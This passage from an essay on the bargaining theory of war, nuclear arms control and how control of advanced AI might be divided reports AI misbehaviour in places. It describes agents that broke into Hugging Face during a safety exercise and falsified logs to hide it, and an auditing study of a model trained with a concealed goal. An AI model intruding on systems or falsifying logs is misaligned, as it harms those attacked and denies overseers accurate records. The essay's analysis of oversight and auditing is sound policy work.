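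These models show when war is possible but are much worse at predicting when it will happen. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Many states have also declined peacefully. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power in the late nineteenth century, and Britain gave way in several disputes with the Americans.

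### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years the Americans had a decisive weapon and expected to lose their monopoly on it, so they were in much the same position as B.

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to negotiate. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee doubted that inspectors could catch cheating if governments ran the plants. In June the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version, in which no country could veto the punishment of violators and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet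 delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs before settling the controls.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have had to trust the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any. Subjects who want to buy out a dictator face the same difficulty. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

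Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and spies were sending him American designs. Historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any agreement that left him without a bomb, and about how much Baruch wanted him to accept the plan.

Some people concluded, as B does, that fighting early was better. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Talk of preventive war continued after the first Soviet test, while the Americans still had far more bombs. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that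 he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week. The government disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because of moral objections and partly because a quick victory was unlikely. It had only about 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence analysts also thought in 1948 that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so the United States seemed to have more time than it did. In the model, either the prospect of a costly war or a slower shift in power could keep the peace, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

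Even a very destructive weapon gives a state little leverage in disputes where nobody expects the state to use it. The United States won surprisingly few concessions while it was the only country with the atomic bomb. During that time, Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. He probably doubted that Truman would destroy Soviet cities to end the blockade.

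### Treaties between states that could retaliate

By the late 1960s each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other. Most of the important arms treaties came after that. In 1972 the two countries limited their missile launchers and defences against missiles. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

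The threat of retaliation made these deals easier in two ways. It made war extremely destructive for both sides, so neither gained much from attacking before the other grew stronger. It also made cheating less useful. A country that hides ten bombs has a monopoly if both sides have promised to destroy all of theirs, but ten more bombs hardly matter when both have thousands. Baruch's plan therefore needed nearly perfect inspection, while the 1972 treaties could rely on satellites that counted launchers.

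The treaties limiting missile defences make sense for the same reason. A country that could stop every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation, so each side became safer by agreeing to remain vulnerable.

This is good evidence that rivals can bargain without a ruler above them, but not that the arrangement was safe. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that nuclear close calls have averaged more than one a decade. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain thought war had begun and, by the best-known account, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been about 45 percent,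 so the world's survival so far doesn't show that the risk was small.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports the case for concentrating dangerous capabilities. It recognises five nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might make the world more peaceful, because each would fear attacking the others. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces have accidents and that some would guard their weapons badly. Arkhipov's story supports Sagan, since fear of nuclear war did not stop his captain from misreading the situation.

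The weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that most members gave up their leverage first. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years later all five still have their weapons. Ukraine's experience may make other countries more reluctant to disarm. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. However, Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it gave up less leverage than people often think.

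### Whether weaker states unite against a strong one

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues studied eight international systems over more than two thousand years and found no general tendency towards balance. The finding matters because many theorists expect states to join forces against any country that threatens to dominate them. If states always did, nobody would need to worry much about one government getting far ahead.

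In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. The rivals had earlier formed alliances against Qin, but Qin made separate deals with some of them and bribed officials in others. Each rival also had reason to let its neighbours do the fighting. The states around the Mediterranean similarly failed to stop Rome, whose internal checks Polybius admired.

Wohlforth and colleagues thought a conqueror's ability to govern what it had taken mattered a great deal. A state that can tax and recruit from conquered people becomes stronger with every victory. AI might make conquests easier to hold by making administration and policing cheaper. But none of Qin's victims could destroy Qin's capital after losing a war, whereas several countries could do that to an aggressor today. The ancient cases therefore show that we shouldn't assume a balance of power will appear, but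 they are a poor guide to how likely one is now.

### Deudney's alternative to a world ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that people face two dangers, violent disorder among states and a government strong enough to oppress them. Giving one authority all the weapons ends the disorder but makes oppression more likely. He proposes that states protect themselves by binding one another, rather than by relying on a balance of power or submitting to a single authority. No state could then easily attack another, and nobody would rule them all. He calls this condition negarchy.

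His main historical example is the early United States. The thirteen states feared both wars among themselves and a new king. Under the Constitution they gave up the right to make treaties or keep peacetime armies without Congress's consent, but they kept their own militias. The federal government had only a small army, and Congress controlled its funding.

Applied to nuclear weapons, Deudney's idea implies arms control deep enough to stop any country from launching a sudden attack. It also implies restraints inside each country. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so power over the most destructive weapons is dispersed among nine governments but highly concentrated within some of them.

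The American union fell into civil war in 1861, which weakens it as an example. The states also shared a language, had just fought on the same side, and had an ocean between them and Europe's great powers. Rival nuclear states have few of those advantages. Hobbes would ask who enforces the agreement, since Deudney's system has no final judge. It depends on members noticing violations in time and keeping enough power to resist whoever breaks the rules.

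### How AI changes the bargain

AI could shift power faster than nuclear weapons did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, early 2025) estimates that the computation used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while the amount needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. If AI systems took over most AI research, progress could become faster still, and a lead of a few months might matter as much as a lead of years once did.

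If a decisive technology sped up events, diplomats would not speed up with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

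*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. The essay argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. A government that expects its rival to become unstoppable has little reason to believe the rival's promises about how it will behave afterwards.

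This argument is weakest in assuming that the leader would become unstoppable. A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate even if its rival has much better AI, unless that AI can find the submarines or stop their missiles. Those same weapons make a preventive war extremely dangerous, so a state that is falling behind will probably look for something less dangerous.

AI is also easier to copy than a bomb, because a spy who steals a trained model can run as many copies as he has computers for. Theft could keep any monopoly short, which would make a sudden shift in power less likely. It would also make an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty harder to enforce, although advanced chips are scarce, and restricting them could help in the way that restricting enriched uranium does for nuclear weapons.

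Verification is another problem. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but a photograph doesn't show whether a data centre's computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A limit on computers also becomes weaker over time. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a computer with 1/27 of the power needed to train a model today will be powerful enough in three years.

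### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a less destructive alternative to preventive war in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, and that the prospect of this would deter states from trying. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. The three called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described relations between the great powers.

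In the model of A and B, sabotage lets B slow A's rise while losing less than it would in a war. A has a reason to negotiate if it believes the sabotage would succeed. The threat of sabotage is a kind of power to block, so it could give a trailing state some say over how the leader proceeds.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that this deterrent is much less certain than the nuclear one. A government may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence, and may doubt that sabotage would delay the rival for long. Governments have not agreed on which training run would justify an attack, whereas any of them would recognise a nuclear explosion. A state could also hide or bury its data centres, or spread the work among many of them.

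Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly reply that deterrence doesn't have to be certain to make a government more careful. The deeper difference is that a state can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, whereas sabotage of this kind would punish it for making progress, which its companies want to do anyway and which it may see as necessary for its own safety. The victim might also take an attack on its data centres for the start of a larger war.

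AI systems could cause such an attack by accident. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Both the platform and the agents' developer were American. If the target had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might easily have mistaken the break-in for sabotage.

### Checking promises about computers

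A promise to limit AI is worth more if the other side can check it. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would record how they trained it. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the records matched. They would also track sales of advanced chips to know where to look.

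Sampling can work well. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips were being used to break the rules, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But the sample would not include chips that the government had hidden.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six fairly independent ways to verify compliance. Some use security features in chips or separate monitoring devices, and others rely on people such as whistleblowers. Having several would help if one failed. They found that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested most of the technology, and warned that governments could abuse it. As with Bostrom's surveillance recordings, one safeguard would be to let several independent parties block any use of the data.

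Smuggling could leave a register of chips incomplete. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. An inspector who visited only the legal data centres inside China would miss both.

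### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these schemes would require. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss the loss of control over AI. The Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

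The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to break into computer systems. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during trade negotiations. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but refers only to AI.

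An incident channel addresses the problem of private information, since a government that quickly admits to an accident may persuade the other that it was not an attack, but it does nothing about the race itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

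Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the official news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

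Even a detailed promise of this kind would be very hard to check. An officer who approves every target a machine suggests, a few seconds after seeing it, is technically involved in the decision. The promise may still be useful, because each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war.

The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Fearon's and Powell's work suggests that the further ahead the Americans seem likely to get, the less China can rely on their promises about how they will use their lead. If the United States gave up its lead, it would have to rely on China's promises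 instead.

Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has given a different reason for restraint. In an essay on 22 November he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If both governments believed this, winning would be worth much less to them, and each would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on trusting the other. Neither seems to believe it yet. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any global regulation that might hold it back.

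The two governments have leverage over each other. The United States can withhold chips, and China can withhold minerals that manufacturers need for chips and weapons. On 24 November, despite the new American restrictions, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Each side can reverse such concessions within weeks if the other cheats, so the two governments need little trust to make them. A country that stopped training its most capable models might not be able to catch up so quickly if its rival cheated.

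## Who should control the most capable AI: one body, a few or many

The United States and China are bargaining over AI systems that neither government built. A few private companies train the most capable models, and their executives largely decide who may use them and for what. Many people dislike this arrangement but disagree about what should replace it. Some want a single body in charge, some want a few developers under outside supervision, and some want anyone to be able to run a capable model. Others would rather design AI systems that refuse to serve a tyrant, or delay building the most powerful systems.

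### One project

Herd also argues for a single controller because widely shared AI could be too dangerous, an argument that doesn't depend on his hope that secure power improves people. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of force, so armed neighbours can hold one another in check. An AI that can improve itself and design new weapons might give its owner far more force than anyone expected. If millions of people had one, somebody would probably use it to do enormous harm. Preventing this would take constant surveillance of all the owners, which would concentrate power again. Herd makes an exception for models too weak to do this, and thinks sharing them might even help.

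A single project could also stop racing. A company with a rival three months behind can't easily spend six months on safety tests, but a developer without rivals can take as long as it likes. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. The plan resembles the international authority that an American committee designed for uranium in 1946, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if every country that could build such a system agrees to the ban.

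Cotton-Barratt thinks a project that could take over the world would wrong everybody else even if its leaders meant well. Other countries, companies and people would lose their leverage without being asked, and would then depend on the project's goodwill, like a slave with a kind master. He also expects such a project to attract people who want to control it. He accepts that a single project might still be the best option, since separate projects find it harder to agree on safety standards. One compromise he considers is for a single project to train the models and license them to many companies to adapt and sell, though whoever grants the licences could also withdraw them.

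In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western AI project with having several. Merging the projects would stop Western companies from racing one another, but China might respond by speeding up. A merged project might be easier to guard against spies, but it might also attract more of them. The clearest effect was that power would become much more concentrated, and they tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake. In a later report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

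A joint project would be safer if no member could direct it alone. Suppose three governments each hold a key. Each independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse the AI, and a 10 percent chance of refusing something useful:

| Who has to agree | Chance of misuse | Chance that a useful action fails |
|---|---|---|
| One government in sole charge | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
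| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring any two keys is better than sole control on both counts. But the figures are based on the assumption that the governments decide independently. If they agree to divide the world among themselves, as three monarchs once divided Poland, requiring two keys does not protect anyone else.

### A few developers under outside checks

Dean Ball wants neither a dominant developer nor the most extreme decentralisation. He points out that the American founders borrowed their language of balance from Newton's astronomy, and a solar system can be balanced even though its bodies differ in size. He would limit collective action to a few serious risks and keep it as modest as possible. Otherwise he wants laws that help individuals and small organisations compete.

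Ball also wants investigators to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, and he wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. These aims conflict when an anonymous user does something dangerous, and he admits that his principles are in tension. He doesn't yet say who would decide such a case.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design, which treats advanced AI as a fourth actor beside the people, the state and private enterprises. It argues that governments misclassify AI when they regulate it as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Some AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, so they affect society much as institutions do. The paper doesn't claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights.

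They then ask how much of five kinds of power each actor has: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people know, and narrative power concerns the stories they tell about it. The aim is a federal system in which the four actors check one another, as the branches of government do in Madison's design. Analysing power this way helps to spot problems that product-safety law misses. For example, a chatbot might be safe for each customer while the company that owns it gains influence over what a whole country believes.

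Madison's officials needed independence as well as the means and the motive to resist, and an AI system may have no independence. The company that trains it shapes its goals and can retrain it if it resists. The company and the AI, two of the four actors, may then act as one, like a president and a congress from the same party. The design seems to work best where the state and the public can inspect the AI without relying on the company.

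Having only a few developers makes supervision practical, since a regulator can visit five companies but not five million users. But a small group of companies can also collude or capture the regulator more easily, which is why Cotton-Barratt thinks that having several projects would relieve much, but not all, of his worry about a single one.

### Wide access

In *Plural AI*, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with his family's stories about it. He classes AI with the printing press and the internet, not with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope's fear was justified only on the Church's behalf.

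On security, Naam argues that defenders need good tools too. He expects attacks on software to get worse for a while, because attackers adopt new tools faster, but he expects defence to win in the long run. He adds that many attackers already use closed models by bypassing their safeguards. He thinks several competing closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, add protection.

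The comparison with printing is incomplete because a press can print instructions for a crime but can't carry them out. Naam has said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. Herd expects future systems to be that dangerous, so much of their disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and they could both be right about different models.

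The longer open models lag behind closed ones, the more time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers get the same capabilities. Suppose a new closed model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who get it first fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. About 530 flaws would remain for attackers if an equally capable open model appeared after six months, and about 280 if it appeared after twelve.

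Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the lag between closed and open models is probably similar. That lag depends on the test, though, and the research group Epoch AI put the average at about three months in 2025.

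When a company publishes a model's weights, it decides for everyone and can't take them back. If five developers could each publish a dangerous model, the one least worried about the danger determines whether it gets published, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. These risks seem acceptable while the worst likely misuse is a wave of fraud, but much less so if it could be a pandemic.

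Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes these dangers seriously and does not want openness regardless of the risk. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a few companies now decide who can do research at the frontier. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which its products could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using them to train competing models. The company changed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that it assumed it had the right to make that decision.

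He proposes a research commons with its own computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments and donors. He doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks it could pursue ideas they overlook. The commons could let many more independent scientists look for faults in the most capable models without giving everyone a copy. But companies would have to share those models, and they could refuse.

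Open weights may also do less against a tyrant than their supporters hope. A citizen who runs one copy of a model at home can get advice that the government would like to suppress, which is valuable. But a government that runs a million copies in its data centres has little to fear from her, because she can't withhold anything it needs.

### AI that refuses to serve a coup

If machines replace soldiers, somebody has to give them orders. If the president alone could command them, he could use them to stage a coup. If the orders also needed the approval of the speaker of the House and the heads of the armed forces, those few people could seize power together. Requiring a majority of voters to approve each order with private digital keys would be safer, but it is hard to imagine an army working that way. A proposal from October 2026 is therefore to design the machines to refuse to take part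 in a coup, just as human soldiers might refuse.

The proposal is nicknamed "Kemalist AI", after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army came to see itself as the guardian of his secular republic. The name is also a warning. Turkey's generals overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the new regime hanged the prime minister. They took power again in 1980. A machine that can only refuse orders is much less dangerous than a guardian that can remove a government, because it can block others but can't act alone.

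Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, draws a similar line. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed, and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether those seeking power use a fair process such as an election, remain accountable to the courts and the press, and act openly. Claude may object and decline, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or resist Anthropic's legitimate attempts to correct it or shut it down.

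However, Anthropic wrote these rules and can change them, and the constitution doesn't fully cover some models that the company trains for special purposes. Someone who trusts Anthropic's current leaders would also have to trust their successors and anyone who could force them to change the rules. If Claude remains under human control, it can't prevent such a change, so its refusal depends on people protecting the rules.

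Copies of one model also lack the independence that made human soldiers a check. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 5 percent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and 30 refusals are enough to stop the operation. If the soldiers decide independently, about 50 will refuse, so the operation almost certainly fails. If 1,000 machines run the same model and it has a 5 percent chance of refusing, they all refuse or all obey, and the operation goes ahead 95 percent of the time. Training could make refusal far more likely than 5 percent, but a single error in training would still affect every machine.

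Some people would go further and let AI govern. An AI might stand for president, or each voter might have an AI representative that knows their opinions and votes on laws for them unless they overrule it. Amodei rejects government by AI. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he says defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions than democracy, but people should not give up legitimacy or self-government for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to AI.

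Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety, takes a similar view in *All Watched Over* (2026). He thinks that developers should train safeguards into a model, but that its good character can't replace the democratic process. He credits America's survival to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. He also doubts that centralising power first can lead to a decentralised future, and compares the idea to revolutions that end in dictatorship.

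### Not building it for now

Zvi thinks every plan he has seen for controlling superintelligence either leaves AI systems in charge or soon fails. He finds no working account of how people would govern the technology democratically, as companies say they will. He concludes that the only reasonable plan is not to build superintelligent AI. This would avoid both a human dictator with a perfect army and an AI that nobody can control. Ordinary people would also keep the leverage their work gives them.

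A ban on building such a system would require everyone able to build one to hold back for as long as the danger lasted. Each company or state would therefore need a way to stop the others, which requires inspections and penalties for cheating. A world government could provide these, but so could several states that monitored one another's data centres, as the superpowers counted each other's missiles. The ban would concentrate less power if its enforcers could only stop work on AI and had no AI of their own.

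Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes developers can make it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the United States has a large enough lead to be more careful, and that Amodei gives no good reason for believing he could build superintelligence safely. Zvi also thinks Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that covered every relevant developer. If he would, his objection is that an agreement is unlikely, which inspectors could help with, but if he would oppose even that pause, better inspection won't persuade him.

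### Where the camps talk past each other

People who want a single project mostly fear that someone will act alone. People who want wide access mostly fear that nobody will be able to say no to whoever is in charge. Each proposal reduces the danger its supporters have in mind, and often increases the other:

| Arrangement | Who could do great harm alone | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| One project | Whoever directs the project | People whose consent its charter requires, if it requires any |
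| A few developers under outside checks | The head of a developer that escapes its checks | Regulators, courts and, in some cases, the other developers |
| Wide access | Anyone with a dangerous enough model and the computers to run it | Almost nobody once the weights are public |
| AI that refuses illegitimate orders | Whoever can secretly change its training | The AI systems, while their rules remain intact |
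| Not building for now | Nobody, unless somebody cheats | Every state able to detect and punish cheating |

Naam and Konwinski can fairly object that their opponents overlook abuse by whoever is at the top, and Herd can fairly reply that they overlook misuse by individuals at the bottom. But giving more people the power to block uses of AI does not require giving more people the power to act alone. For instance, certain military uses of AI could require a legislature's approval without any legislator having a copy of the model. Likewise, a researcher who examines a closed model could warn the public about it without being able to release it.

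This doesn't settle every case. If a veto slows the defence against a cyberattack, people may die. Wide access to ordinary models also protects people in a way that a veto doesn't, because they can learn, work or criticise the government without asking anyone's permission. Still, the two camps could agree on a lot if they argued about particular powers instead of openness in general.

### Tools that could keep control divided

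Most tools for dividing control were not law in December 2026:

| Tool | Who could block what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | A supplier could withhold its own part of the force | American practice, and a proposal as a firm rule |
| Approval by more than one party | Each party could stop a dangerous order or a change to a model | Mostly a proposal |
| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Evaluators could report a problem but not stop it | Company promises |
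| Published rules for model behaviour | The model could refuse a user, but its developer could change the rules | Company promises |
| AI bound to follow the law | The model could refuse an illegal order | Proposal |
| A regulator's power over models | An agency could stop a release | Law in the European Union, proposal in the United States |

A government can work around one company's refusal more easily when it has several suppliers. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits. Even so, the refusal hurt Anthropic more than it hurt the government.

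Davidson and colleagues also propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A small share may be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. If a twentieth of an army could take the capital, dividing the army equally among ten commanders would give each of them twice what he needs. The army would have to divide control among more than twenty commanders, or require several to agree before any large force moves. Dividing command also risks fighting between rival forces, as happened in Sudan. Joint approval seems safer because it gives more people a veto without dividing the army.

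The same principle applies inside a company. Davidson and colleagues want security strong enough to stop even senior executives from secretly changing a model or using a version without safeguards. A developer could require several people in different departments to approve any change to a model's training. But they might all obey the chief executive who pays them, so requiring an outside party's approval would be a better check.

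Auditors need access as well as skill. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. This is encouraging but far from proof that auditors would detect a model's secret loyalty to a coup plotter, which would be more dangerous than the goal in the test and which a real plotter would try harder to hide.

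Who pays an auditor also affects what the auditor reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors found 7 percent of plants over the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. AI is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor who wants to please a client has even more room to do so.

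A company that invites outside review, even with good intentions, can still limit what the reviewer shows the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave it sensitive data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made these cuts, but it could not show readers why they should believe the conclusions.

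Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement that full publication could have shown other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, and a regulator could address it by reading the evidence in private, as bank supervisors do, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

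Published rules help outsiders notice when a model has changed, even if they can't prevent the change. OpenAI publishes such rules too. Davidson and colleagues want these rules to forbid helping with a coup, and they want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to give a model a secret loyalty. They also want the rules to apply to government contracts. A rule in a contract is harder to remove quietly because the other party can object.

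Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. Officials and soldiers already have similar duties, so replacing them with AI agents that had no such duties would remove a restraint. A law-following AI would obstruct a general who ignored the constitution. It would have been less useful in El Salvador, where the ruling party replaced the judges and then changed the rules by vote, because the protection it offers depends on who makes and interprets the law.

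Some requirements already have legal force. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require independent audits. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy this law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk. But the Commission can only block access to the European market, so it could not stop a company from using the model in its own American laboratory.

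### The attempt to slow down together

In autumn 2026 the leading developers tried to reach their own bargain. On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he wrote that current models would let researchers use the extra time well.

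He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take whatever others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon replied that his company would do the same, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

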